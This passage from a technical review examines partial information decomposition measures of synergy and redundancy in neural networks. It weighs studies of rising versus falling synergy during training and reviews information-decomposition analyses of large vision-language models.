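When Ehrlich and colleagues combined the ten neurons into five pairs, complexity fell in much the same way as in the narrow layers. This is limited evidence that the true complexity fell, because grouping gives only a range for it. If the grouped value fell from 2 to 1.2, for example, the true value would lie between 2 and 4 at first and between 1.2 and 2.4 later, so it might not have fallen. The range widens as the groups get larger. If 1,000 neurons were divided into five equal groups, the upper limit would be 200 times the lower one. Ehrlich and colleagues accept that the method is impractical for large networks.

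They also compared C with a measure based on work by Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, which averages over all groups of the same size. The averaged measure fell early in training, then fluctuated at a fairly high level, and did not fall from layer to layer. To see how the two can differ, suppose one neuron out of five carries the whole answer and the other four carry nothing. C is 1, because a reader who knows where to look needs only that neuron. The averaged measure is 3, because a reader who picks neurons at random needs three on average to find it. A low C therefore means the information is easy to read for someone who knows which neurons to read.

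### One copy or several

A complexity of 1 also leaves open whether one neuron carries a piece of information or many do. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, separate these cases with two measures that need no redundancy function. Their group includes Rosas and Mediano, who worked on the study by Proca and colleagues, as well as Ehrlich, Makkeh and Wibral, who worked on representational complexity. The *degree of redundancy* is the average number of single neurons that can each supply a piece of information. The *degree of vulnerability* is the average number of neurons whose individual loss would make it unavailable:

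r = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(all;Y)

v = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all others) / I(all;Y)

The vertical bar means that the values of the other neurons are already known. If three neurons each hold a copy of the same bit, r is 3 and v is 0. If the bit is the parity of all three, r is 0 and v is 3. If only one neuron holds the bit, r and v are both 1.

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers of the same kind as those of Ehrlich and colleagues. Redundancy generally rose during training, though in the two deeper layers it dipped before rising again. It was higher in those two layers than in the first, but neither of the two was consistently higher than the other. Vulnerability fell in every layer of every network. As training went on, the label became available from more single neurons.

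Neither measure alone proves that synergy fell. A layer that holds half of its information in four copies and the other half only in combinations has a redundancy of 2, so extra copies can hide synergy that remains. Vulnerability does not detect information that any two of three neurons can supply but no single neuron can. Still, the changes in both measures agree with the fall in C, and neither measure depends on shared exclusions, so the trend in digit classifiers is unlikely to be only a product of that function.

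When the researchers set single neurons to zero, those with higher vulnerability also tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy (rank correlation 0.72). Dropout, which here switched off one random neuron in a layer on each training pass, cut that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold. The average loss of accuracy from removing a neuron fell from 2.8–16.9 per cent, depending on the layer, to less than 0.3 per cent. Redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers, so dropout made these networks robust without adding many copies of the information to single neurons.

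The researchers also examined an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. They varied the width of that layer from 12 to 20 neurons. Narrower layers were less redundant and more vulnerable, which fits the idea that a network with fewer neurons depends more on each one.

### From redundant to unique information

Seven years before *Synergistic information supports modality integration* was published, Tax and colleagues followed a different kind of network through training. They used restricted Boltzmann machines, which have one visible and one hidden layer, with connections only between the layers. These generative networks learn the joint probabilities of images and labels and can produce new examples. The researchers trained 100 of them, each with 20 hidden neurons, on handwritten digits and averaged the PID terms over sampled pairs. They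 measured redundancy with I_min, but other measures gave qualitatively the same results.

In a short first phase of training, pairs of neurons carried mostly redundant information about the digit. In the second phase, unique information became dominant as the neurons specialised. The mutual information between neurons rose early and then fell almost to zero. About half of the neurons individually lost information about the digit while the other half kept gaining it, and the networks as a whole continued to improve.

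This supports the claim that neurons specialise, but not that synergy falls. Synergy between pairs of neurons rose steadily throughout training, along with the total information. Unique information also grew, while redundancy declined. Tax and colleagues suggest that some neurons lost individual information because they had come to rely more on synergy.

Looking only at pairs of neurons may also explain why this result seems to conflict with the rising redundancy that Gutknecht and colleagues measured. Suppose one group of neurons distinguishes round digits from angular ones, and another detects a horizontal stroke. Every neuron has duplicates within its group, yet a pair drawn from different groups carries mostly unique information. Gutknecht and colleagues consider their results consistent with this arrangement, in which neurons specialise but still have backups.

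Tax and colleagues also compared fully trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden neurons. The error rate fell from about 20 per cent in the smallest network to about 5 per cent in the largest, but each neuron in the larger networks carried less information about the digit. The synergistic share for larger groups of neurons peaked in larger networks. A trend towards information being readable from single neurons in a layer of five neurons might therefore be weaker in a wide layer.

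### Compression in logic-gate networks

Proca, who later led the main study supporting rising synergy, found evidence of compression in a 2021 master's thesis, *Jack of All Trades, or Master of One*. The thesis used the same kinds of logic-gate network and Animal-AI agent as the later study. In the logic-gate networks, synergy and redundancy were both high between the inputs and the first hidden layer and dropped sharply between the first and second hidden layers, with or without dropout. Proca concluded that networks compress both into unique information when they can, because storing a fact in one neuron takes less space than spreading it over several.

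The thesis inferred the rise in unique information from the fall in redundancy and synergy. This inference fails for a whole layer. If five of ten neurons carry the same bit, that bit is neither redundant across all ten, nor unique, nor synergistic. For pairs, the inference works only if the total information stays the same, and a pair that includes an idle neuron may carry very little. The drop between layers is consistent with the trend that Ehrlich and colleagues found with depth, but it does not show where the information went.

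The Animal-AI results suggest how the two trends could coexist. Agents trained on a single XOR task had little or no synergy in their later layers. When agents that had learned 2-bit XOR moved on to the 3-bit version, synergy dropped at first, then rose above its earlier level, including in the later layers. Proca interprets this to mean that a network compresses information when it can specialise in one task, and that when the task changes, it uses synergy to get new information out of what it has already learned.

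However, the thesis reports a similar rise in synergy when the new task only had a longer platform, and so no new input to combine. Synergy between the inputs and the first layer was higher after training on platforms of length 10 and then 20, and levelled off only at 30. Proca and colleagues later found no significant increase with distance and used that result as part of their argument. The thesis reports synergy in bits, while the later paper reports it as a share of total information. A longer platform exposes the agent to more positions, so total information may have grown and increased synergy too. If so, the contrast between the two curricula, which is central to the claim about integration, depends on whether synergy is normalised.

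### Beyond one label and one modality

The digit and photograph classifiers learned a single label from a single kind of input, and they had more capacity than they needed. Five neurons with eight levels each can hold up to 15 bits, while a digit's label takes only 3.32. Ehrlich and colleagues' reasoning implies that a layer closer to its capacity would have to store more information in combinations of neurons. A network that has to retain several tasks in a few neurons could therefore keep more synergy than these classifiers did, even if training made the information for each task easier to read.

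Image classification is also an easy case for single neurons because many parts of the input reveal the answer. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) divides images into components, such as bands of coarse and fine detail, and finds that many different components predict the class. In CIFAR10, the components had a lot of redundant and synergistic information about the class and little unique information. The trained network kept some of this redundancy in its features. In contrast, a network that learns 3-bit XOR has to use all three inputs.

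A full decomposition is also impractical for more than five neurons. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) extends the redundancy function to continuous activations, so researchers no longer need networks whose activations take only a few fixed levels, but this does not reduce the number of terms. A later section covers the evidence about single neurons in language models, which comes from other methods.

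None of these studies measured representational complexity in a network trained on several tasks or modalities. Gutknecht and colleagues tested only the digit classifier and the autoencoder, although their measures would scale to such a network. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) provides the nearest result, from a simple feed-forward network trained on a set of tasks about the meanings of concepts. For each task, the method assigns probabilities to patterns of switched-off units, then calculates how much accounting for dependencies between units reduces uncertainty about the pattern. The average reduction was only 4.62 per cent, so the units mattered largely independently of one another.

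This is some evidence that learning several tasks does not always make a network rely heavily on combinations of units. But the measure concerns which units a task needs, not how much information they carry together about the answer. The figure also describes only the trained network, so it cannot show whether this reliance rose or fell during training.

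## Whether the reported rise comes from the definition of synergy

Proca and colleagues report that synergy rises with the number of inputs a task requires, while Ehrlich and colleagues report that training makes information readable from single neurons. They measured different quantities, so both can be right about the same network. But the definition of synergy is a problem for the first claim, because the two redundancy functions Proca and colleagues used, MMI and I_min, give positive synergy even when two neurons carry unrelated facts and nothing combines them. The reported rise could therefore mean only that the networks carried more separate facts.

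### The two designs side by side

In the table, the middle column describes the work of Proca and colleagues and the right-hand column that of Ehrlich and colleagues.

| Choice | Rising synergy | Falling complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Joint state of the next layer | Correct label |
| Redundancy function | MMI, with I_min as a check | Shared exclusions |
| Units taken together | Two at a time, averaged over pairs | All five neurons in a layer |
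| Normalisation | Synergy as a share of the total information | Average group size, weighted by information |
| Activations | Continuous, then binned or fitted with a Gaussian copula | Four or eight levels built into the network |
| Task | Several inputs or several tasks | One label for each image |
| Main comparison | Between tasks, after training | During training and between layers |

The last row alone removes much of the apparent conflict, because complexity could fall as a network learns each of two tasks and still end up higher for the harder task.

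The two measures can disagree even when taken at the same moment. Suppose all ten neurons in a layer carry A, the answer to one task. Complexity is 1, and pairwise synergy under MMI is 0. The network then learns a second task, and five of the neurons switch to its answer, B. Each answer can still be read from a single neuron, so complexity is 1 for each label. But the average pairwise synergy about a next layer that receives both answers rises from 0 to 0.28, as calculated below.

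The fall in complexity also depends on the redundancy function. A one-hot output for ten equally frequent digits has a complexity of 1 under shared exclusions but 4.43 under MMI, so hidden layers that came to resemble this output would have low complexity under the first function and high complexity under the second. Gutknecht and colleagues also measured degrees of redundancy and vulnerability, which support the trend and don't require a redundancy function. The original experiments provide no equivalent support for the claim that synergy rises with integration.

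### The two-bit copy

In the system researchers call the *two-bit copy*, two independent neurons each carry one fair bit, and the target consists of both bits. Each neuron determines one of the target's bits, and nothing compares the two.

Each neuron alone gives 1 bit about the target, and the pair gives 2. MMI sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single amounts, which is 1 bit, leaving 1 bit of synergy. I_min gives the same answer because each neuron provides 1 bit of specific information about each of the four possible outcomes. Under both functions, half of the information is redundant and half is synergistic, although neither neuron carries any information about the other's bit.

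Harder, Salge and Polani raised this objection to I_min in 2013. As Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, explain, their complaint was that I_min treats the same amount of information as if it were the same information. They proposed the *identity property* as a remedy. When the target is simply the two sources put together, redundancy should equal the mutual information between those sources:

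R = I(X₁;X₂)

For independent bits this is zero, so each neuron has one unique bit and the synergy is zero as well.

The best-known measure with this property is BROJA, published by Bertschinger and colleagues in 2014. It holds fixed how each source relates to the target on its own, then finds the least information about the target that two such sources could carry together. Synergy is whatever the actual pair carries beyond that minimum. In XOR, neither input alone is related to the output, so the minimum is zero and the synergy is 1 bit. In the two-bit copy, the target reveals both sources, so their separate relations to it determine the whole system. The minimum therefore equals the actual 2 bits, and the synergy is zero.

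| Redundancy function | Copy: redundancy | Copy: unique to each source | Copy: synergy | XOR: synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| I_min | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of these four, only BROJA gives the copy and XOR different amounts of synergy. MMI does separate them by synergy as a share of the total, which is 50 per cent for the copy and 100 per cent for XOR. Shared exclusions has a milder form of the same problem, with shares of 21 and 42 per cent, so the problem also affects the complexity values of Ehrlich and colleagues.

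The copy matters here because the next layer of a network often preserves much of what the previous layer contained. If it preserves the states of two neurons exactly, their MMI synergy is

S = min{ H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁) }

where H(X₁|X₂) is the uncertainty about the first neuron that remains once the second is known. This quantity depends only on how much the two neurons differ from each other. What the next layer does with them has no effect on it, and BROJA synergy is zero for every such pair. If neurons become less alike as they specialise, as Tax and colleagues observed in their generative networks, MMI can register the specialisation as a rise in synergy.

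A rise in MMI synergy still shows that the units have become harder to substitute for one another, but not that the information is available only from the two together, which is what *synergy* normally means.

Agreement between MMI and I_min is only weak evidence that the rise doesn't come from the definition of synergy, because the two functions fail in the same way. A review by Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against a long list of proposed properties, and MMI and I_min differ on only one property. Both are among the six measures, along with shared exclusions, that assign redundancy to independent sources in the two-bit copy, while the other 13 assign none.

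### Two calculations with idealised layers

How large could the effect be? The following calculations use invented layers, not data from the networks that Proca and colleagues trained.

In a simple example, a network takes three independent bits as input, and the target is its first hidden layer. At first the layer copies bits 1 and 2, each into its own neuron, and ignores bit 3. Bits 1 and 2 form a two-bit copy, so that pair's normalised synergy is 0.5. The other two pairs include bit 3 and have no synergy. The average over the three pairs is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

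If the layer also copies bit 3 into its own neuron, all three pairs are two-bit copies. Average synergy then triples to 0.5, although no neuron in the layer combines any bits.

This closely resembles the step from 2-bit to 3-bit XOR in Animal-AI, while a longer platform would leave the average at 0.17. So the calculation reproduces the contrast between the two curricula even if no integration occurs in the measured layer.

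**Ten specialised neurons.** Five neurons carry bit A, five carry bit B, and the next layer receives both bits. Of the 45 pairs, 20 join two neurons with the same bit and have no synergy. The other 25 join an A neuron to a B neuron and have a normalised synergy of 0.5 each:

(25 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 45 = 0.28

Every neuron here is fully specialised and has four exact duplicates. The average pairwise MMI synergy would be 0 if all ten neurons carried A, and 0.5 if each carried a different bit, so it grows with the number of different bits in the layer.

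The NeuroGym results follow a similar pattern. A network that keeps track of two modalities must represent more separate quantities than one that uses a single modality, and a network that forgets its first task represents fewer still. The networks trained on interleaved tasks with different modalities could therefore have scored highest even if each neuron had served only one modality.

BROJA gives zero synergy at every stage of both calculations. The calculations show that the reported patterns can arise without any combining of inputs, but not that they arose that way. Neurons in a trained network rarely carry clean, independent bits, and a network that solves XOR has to combine its inputs somewhere. The published values are not enough to tell how much of the rise came from combining the inputs and how much came from carrying them to where they are combined.

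### Targets made of several neurons

For the NeuroGym experiments, Proca and colleagues used only MMI, reasoning that it is very similar to I_min for Gaussian variables and identical in some cases. However, Barrett's proof covers only targets that are a single number, and the NeuroGym target was a hidden layer of ten neurons.

MMI and BROJA can give very different amounts of synergy. In Barrett's example, where the target is the sum of two sources plus noise, both measures count 58 per cent of the information as synergy. If the target instead has two components, each a noisy copy of one source with the same correlation of 0.5, each source still carries 0.21 bits and together they carry 0.42. MMI counts half of this as synergy, while BROJA counts none.

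MMI synergy therefore reflects the adding of sources when the target is a single number, but its share is nearly as high when the target has several parts and the network keeps the sources apart. For any two independent sources that affect separate parts of the target, MMI synergy equals the information in the weaker source, so the share rises towards 50 per cent as the two become equally informative. A network that starts to use a second modality as much as the first would show this increase even if it kept the two apart.

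Venkatesh and Schamberg developed a measure for Gaussian targets with several components. It extends Barrett's result by quantifying how far one source is from being able to replace the other in any decision about the target. According to Liardi and colleagues, it has the identity property but works for only two sources at a time. That limit would not matter for a pairwise analysis like the one in NeuroGym.

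### Objections to the identity property

Some researchers dispute that the two-bit copy should have zero redundancy. Its four outcomes can be labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, or equally well A, B, C and D. Relabelling them changes no probability, but the target no longer looks like two separate bits. With either set of labels, there is one outcome that both sources rule out, and the shared-exclusions measure counts this as redundancy.

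Liardi and colleagues trace the dispute to two ideas of what a decomposition is for, one in which only the probabilities matter and one in which it also matters how the target came about. The objection seems weaker for neural networks than for abstract variables, because a layer consists of separate units and the question is whether any of them combines the sources.

Their practical advice also favours the identity property in cases like NeuroGym. They write that one could expect independent sources to provide only unique information when the target is the joint future state of the same components that serve as sources. Mediano, a co-author of this review, also worked on the study by Proca and colleagues.

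### What no measure can do

Theorems from 2025 and 2026 show that no redundancy function can have every property that researchers would like. Matthias and colleagues proved that three requirements conflict once there are three or more sources:

- No part of the decomposition is negative.
- Renaming outcomes changes nothing.
- Independent sources have no redundancy about a target that consists of those sources.

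Their proof uses three units that carry A, B and the XOR of A and B, the same code that illustrated robustness without copies in the section on dropout. Each unit carries 1 bit about a target that contains only 2 bits in total, so some of the three bits must overlap. But any two of the units are independent and together determine the third, so the last requirement says that no pair overlaps. (The pairwise synergy in that earlier example came from MMI. BROJA gives each pair two unique bits and no synergy.)

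BROJA meets all three requirements when there are only two sources, so the conflict gives no reason to prefer MMI in a pairwise analysis, but it does affect any attempt to extend the identity property to whole layers.

Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which lets an analyst add up the information about a layer one neuron at a time. Matthias and colleagues proved a second theorem, that redundancy cannot obey such a rule if its parts are never negative and renaming the target's values doesn't change it. In one example, the sources are two independent bits, and the target consists of the first source and the XOR of both.

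1. Start with the first source as the target. The second source says nothing about it. Once it is known, the first source has nothing left to add about the XOR. Total redundancy is 0.
2. Start with the XOR. Neither source alone says anything about it. Once it is known, either source reveals the other, so both supply the remaining bit. Total redundancy is 1 bit.

The same target gives different answers depending on the order in which its parts are considered. Liardi and colleagues independently showed that the chain rule conflicts with the original axioms of Williams and Beer, even for two sources. With two sources, the chain rule is the only one of the 20 properties they compared that must be given up, but no existing measure has the other 19. Researchers therefore can't calculate the synergy about a whole network layer by adding up results for its neurons, and a study that used single neurons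 as targets could reach a different result from one that used the layer.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that with three or more sources, no decomposition built on the standard hierarchy of terms can make the terms add up to the total information for every subset of the system. Two systems can have the same value for every term and still differ in their total information.

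Some researchers have responded by calculating synergy without subtraction. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, uses a redundancy measure that works for any number of sources. It measures the most information a variable can have about the target while being no more useful than each source for any decision about the target. Under this measure, independent sources have no redundancy in the two-bit copy. Kolchinsky calculates synergy from a separate quantity because he rejects the assumption that overlaps of information behave like overlaps of sets.

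Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, go further and argue that amounts of information do not add up like parts of a whole. They define synergy as what a joint observation reveals beyond the combined knowledge from each source. By this definition, XOR still has 1 bit of synergy and the copy has none. A simple sum also has none, and neither does an AND gate, which has 0.5 bits under MMI. A claim about how much synergy a network contains is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the definition used.

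### Bins and exact activations

A separate dispute concerns how to estimate information from continuous activations. Ehrlich and colleagues object that binning an ordinary deterministic network measures how its activations cluster, not the true mutual information. Binning can also create synergy, as a small example shows. Let two neurons respond to binary inputs a and b as follows:

Neuron 1 = 2a + 0.5b

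Neuron 2 = 0.5a + 2b

Each neuron takes the values 0, 0.5, 2 and 2.5, one for each combination of inputs. The exact value of either neuron identifies both inputs, so if the next layer preserves the inputs, the two neurons carry 2 redundant bits and no synergy. Dividing the range from 0 to 5 into three equal bins puts neuron 1 in the lowest bin when a is 0 and in the middle bin when a is 1, and does the same to neuron 2 for b. The binned neurons form a two-bit copy, to which MMI assigns 1 bit of synergy.

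Proca and colleagues tried five binning schemes and got similar results with each, so a particular choice of bins is unlikely to explain the results. The four alternatives to their main scheme set the range from the spread of each layer's activations and put about the same number of samples in each bin. Four such bins would separate all four values in the example and remove the synergy. But all five schemes were used with the same two redundancy functions, so varying the bins does not rule out the problem shown by the two-bit copy.

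Building the levels into the network, as Ehrlich and colleagues did, makes the information well defined, but a network restricted to eight levels per neuron may learn a different code from one with continuous activations. Adding noise to each activation also makes the information well defined, but the result then depends on the amount of noise. Gutknecht and colleagues demonstrate this with an error-correcting code that sends four message bits as seven. Without noise, one of the message bits has a degree of redundancy of 1 and a vulnerability of 0. A little noise lowers the degree of redundancy and raises the vulnerability, although the code stays the same. Comparisons between tasks therefore need the same noise level.

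### How Proca and colleagues defend their choices

Proca and colleagues acknowledge that neither MMI nor I_min has a meaningful operational interpretation and that different measures can strongly disagree. They also cite earlier work in which the measures usually gave similar results in practice.

One reason is tractability, since neither function needs the full decomposition. This is a good argument for full-order synergy but a much weaker one for the main results, which came from pairs. BROJA can handle pairs, though it requires solving an optimisation problem for each one.

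The other is comparability with the brain studies that the experiments were meant to explain. Using the same functions makes the numbers comparable, but both sets of results may then have the same problem. Luppi and colleagues used MMI too, and their target was also a joint future state, that of two brain regions.

Gutknecht and colleagues partly check the brain results without using a redundancy function. They measured information flow between 62 cortical regions in magnetic recordings of brain activity from 54 adults at rest. Redundancy was highest in sensorimotor and parietal areas. The sensorimotor result agrees with Luppi and colleagues. The parietal result fits less well, because Proca and colleagues cite parietal cortex among the areas with high synergy. The comparison is loose because the recordings and the question differ from those of the earlier study.

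Proca and colleagues also point to the same general trend in results from two estimators, binning and the Gaussian copula. But they used only one estimator in each experiment, so they did not compare the two on the same data.

Synergy scores could predict lesion damage even if they were only a by-product of the formula, so the finding that removing the highest-synergy neurons did the most harm may be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose nine neurons carry bit A, one neuron carries bit B, and the next layer needs both. The B neuron forms a two-bit copy with each of the others, so its average normalised synergy is 0.5. Each A neuron averages only 0.06, because eight of its nine partners are duplicates. Removing the B neuron, which has the highest score, loses bit B, while removing any one A neuron loses no information.

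The ranking works in this example because it finds the one neuron without a backup. BROJA would assign that neuron one unique bit and no synergy. The lesions show that MMI synergy identifies neurons that matter, but they cannot show that those neurons matter because of the information they carry jointly with others.

### The reanalysis that would decide the matter

The most useful next step would be to measure synergy in the Animal-AI and NeuroGym networks again with BROJA instead of MMI, using the same pairs and targets. That study should also measure the degrees of redundancy and vulnerability, r and v, across all the sources at once, because for two sources they give only the difference between redundancy and synergy.

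The table gives the values to expect for three independent input bits and four idealised layers. Pairs that carry no information count as zero.

| What the layer carries | Pairwise MMI synergy | Pairwise BROJA synergy | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits 1 and 2, separately | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three bits, separately | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the XOR of bits 1 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 2 |
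| Only the parity of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

MMI synergy rises when the layer keeps a third bit separate and falls to zero when the layer combines all three, the reverse of what a measure of integration should do. BROJA removes the false rise, but when computed on pairs it also misses the three-way parity. A vulnerability above 1 reveals the parity, because losing any one input destroys the answer. In a real network that carries both the separate bits and their combinations, the values would fall between these cases.

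The reanalysis should also use each task's correct answer as a target, as well as the next layer. That would show whether the answers become readable from single neurons when a network trains on several tasks, as digit labels do when it trains on one. Training the networks with a fixed number of activation levels would also settle the dispute over binning. The networks are small, so all of this would take little compute.

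If BROJA synergy or vulnerability rises when a task adds an input or a modality, the networks store more information jointly, and Proca and colleagues' conclusion holds. If only MMI synergy rises, the networks have learned to hold more separate pieces of information in different neurons, which would fit the evidence that training makes information readable from single neurons.

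## Synergy between images and text in large multimodal models

Researchers have also measured synergy in multimodal models with billions of parameters, mostly with BROJA, a measure that does not count two separate facts as synergy. They usually ask whether a model's answer depends on the image and the text together, whereas Proca and colleagues asked whether a network's units hold information jointly. A model can have a lot of one kind of synergy and very little of the other.

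### Synergy between inputs and synergy among units

Suppose a picture shows a circle or a square, and the question is either "Is it a circle?" or "Is it a square?", with all four combinations equally likely. The answer is yes when the picture and the question match, so the task is XOR with an image as one input and a sentence as the other. The 1 bit of information that the two inputs provide about the answer is therefore entirely synergistic.

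A model that answers correctly has to combine the inputs somewhere. After that, a single unit can carry the answer, or fifty units can each carry a copy, in which case those fifty units have zero synergy about the answer. A model that reads only text could still have synergy among its units, for example if it stores a fact in the parity of three of them.

Synergy among units also depends on how a layer arranges its information. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two clusters of points in a plane, where the target is the cluster a point belongs to. If the cluster centres lie along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate carries all the information. Rotating the clusters by 45 degrees maximizes both redundancy and synergy between the coordinates, although the total information stays the same. A layer could likewise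 rotate its activations without changing whether the answer requires both the image and the text.

### Estimating synergy between modalities

Liang and colleagues calculate BROJA synergy with two modalities as the sources and the correct label as the target. In their formula, q is any joint distribution that keeps each modality's relation to the label:

q(x₁,y) = p(x₁,y) and q(x₂,y) = p(x₂,y)

S = I_p(X₁,X₂;Y) − min I_q(X₁,X₂;Y)

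Here p is the real distribution, and the minimum is taken over q. In effect, q can re-pair images and texts that have the same label. In the circle-and-square example, re-pairing the "yes" cases can match a circle with the question about squares. When the pairings are random within each answer, the inputs carry no information about the answer, so the minimum is 0 and the synergy is 1 bit.

Liang and colleagues built two estimators. CVX solves the problem exactly when each modality has up to about 100 distinct values, so researchers have to sort images and texts into clusters first. BATCH is an approximation for continuous features and works on small batches of examples:

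1. Two neural networks score every possible pairing of the batch's first-modality and second-modality examples, for each label.
2. A rescaling procedure adjusts the scores until they agree with the predictions of classifiers that see only one modality.
3. Training changes the two networks to find the permitted distribution with the least joint information.

Both estimators gave the exact values for AND, OR and XOR. They were less accurate on artificial high-dimensional data in which the label depended only on the combination of modalities. About 0.56 bits of synergy were available, but CVX estimated 0.14 and BATCH 0.15. BATCH also estimated 0.11 bits of redundancy when there was none. The estimates are therefore better for ranking datasets than for measuring how much synergy they contain.

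| Dataset | Task | Synergy (bits) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Questions about images of simple objects | 5.16 | 83% |
| VQA 2.0 | Questions about photographs | 4.92 | 75% |
| MUStARD | Sarcasm in video clips | 0.30 | 65% |
| UR-FUNNY | Humour in video clips | 0.08 | 50% |
| AV-MNIST | Digits from images and sound | 0.08 | 7% |
| MOSEI | Sentiment in video clips | 0.04 | 5% |

The ranking is plausible because VQA 2.0 pairs the same question with different images so that the question alone does not reveal the answer, while hearing a digit spoken adds little information to a legible image of it. Human annotators agreed with the estimators about the largest component in four of these six datasets. In the other two, which cover humour and sarcasm, the estimators' largest component came second in the human ratings.

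These figures describe what a task requires, which a trained model may not achieve. Across ten model designs, predictions contained an average of 0.21 bits of synergy, compared with 0.41 bits of redundancy and 0.37 bits of unique information. A design that only added the modalities' contributions captured 0.09 bits of synergy, while one that multiplied their features captured 0.33 bits.

### Twenty-six vision-language models

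Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied BATCH to 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The sources were the average image embedding and the average text embedding, the vectors that represent each modality inside the model. The target was the answer option the model chose, whether or not it was correct.

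BATCH also needs the model's predictions from each modality alone. To obtain them, Xiu and colleagues replaced the other modality's embeddings with random noise of similar mean and spread. If the model then gave little probability to any of the options, they treated its prediction as uniform.

This procedure affects what counts as synergy. The text contains both the question and the options, so a model that receives only the image cannot know what option B stands for. In one worked example, all four models spread their probability evenly over the options when they had only the image. If the image alone gives no information about the answer, redundancy and image-unique information are both zero, which leaves

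S = I(image, text; answer) − I(text; answer)

Synergy is then whatever the image adds to the text, from simple lookups, such as finding the colour of a car that the question mentions, to elaborate comparisons. Xiu and colleagues did find that redundancy and image-unique information were generally small, apart from some redundancy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

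Synergy was high on POPE and on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning. It was much lower on Reefknot, which covers relations between objects, and on PMC-VQA, which covers medical images. On those two datasets, models relied more on information unique to the text.

Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate. The correlation across the 26 models was about 0.75 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.36 on Reefknot and 0.43 on PMC-VQA. On MMBench and POPE, high-synergy models also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image (correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). Both results make sense if synergy here mainly measures how much a model uses the image.

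The Qwen and InternVL models consistently had high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. On MMBench, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 1.11 bits of synergy and Gemma3-4B had 0.17.

**Model size.** The table shows how synergy's share of the total changed between models of different sizes on MMBench and POPE, in percentage points.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Small to medium | Medium to large |
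|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5, 7, 72 | +11.9 | +14.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | 2, 8, 78 | +36.8 | +10.6 |
| InternVL3 | 2, 8, 78 | +2.5 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2, 7, 72 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7, 72 | −6.3 | +5.5 |

The share of synergy rose in nine of the ten steps up in model size, though both Qwen2-VL increases were under one percentage point. A larger share does not always mean more bits of synergy. On MMBench, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model had 1.09 bits, slightly less than the 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models therefore tend to have a higher share of synergy, but the effect varies so much between families that size cannot be the only cause.

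Xiu and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and measured each at eight points during training. Synergy stayed close to zero in the first stage, which trains only the connection between the image encoder and a frozen language model. It rose in the second stage, visual instruction tuning, which also trains the language model on questions and answers about images. By the end, synergy was the largest component in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, text-unique information grew more.

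The rise in synergy during instruction tuning may partly reflect the model learning the answer format. Text-unique information was also close to zero in the first stage, although the language model had already learned a great deal from text. If the model was not yet answering with an option letter, the rule for low-confidence predictions would have erased any evidence of what it had learned. The result shows when the model's answers began to depend on both inputs, but the model might have been able to combine them earlier.

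Xiu and colleagues tracked the answer through the network by applying the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. Synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers. Text-unique information then grew until the second-to-last layer and usually dropped at the last one, where synergy rose sharply. The logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for two of the larger models, so this pattern comes from the other four. The sources were the input embeddings at every layer, so the results show at which layer the answer comes to depend on both inputs, not how the units in each layer share the information.

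*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found broadly the same patterns in 20 vision-language models on six benchmarks.

### Video and sound with the question held fixed

Fang and colleagues also studied three models that take video, sound and text. They measured the synergy between the video and the sound, and kept the question in every condition. A model that received the video without the sound therefore still had the question, which removes the main reason why almost any use of the image counts as synergy in the image-and-text studies.

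With this method, synergy was low. On questions about music videos that were meant to require both sight and hearing, it made up only 10 to 13 per cent of the information that video and sound gave about the models' answers. This was no higher than the 12 to 16 per cent on questions that depended mainly on sound. Information unique to the video dominated, and removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points.

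BATCH may underestimate the synergy, as it did on the artificial data. But the small loss of accuracy also suggests that these models often answered from the video alone. A model that accepts several modalities does not necessarily combine them, even when the question seems to require it.

The question still affected synergy. For the same clip, synergy in the late layers fell when Fang and colleagues asked which instrument was playing instead of whether a violin was playing a high pitch. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that synergy depends on what the task requires as well as on which inputs are present.

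### Where the image information goes

*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) came closer to measuring how a model holds information internally. It studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six kinds of question about images. At each layer, the two sources were the average activation at the image's positions in the input sequence and the average at the question's positions.

By the last layer, about 82 per cent of the information about the answer was unique to the question's positions, about 6 per cent was unique to the image's positions, and less than 2 per cent was synergistic. But Xiu and colleagues found that synergy became the largest component in the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 design.

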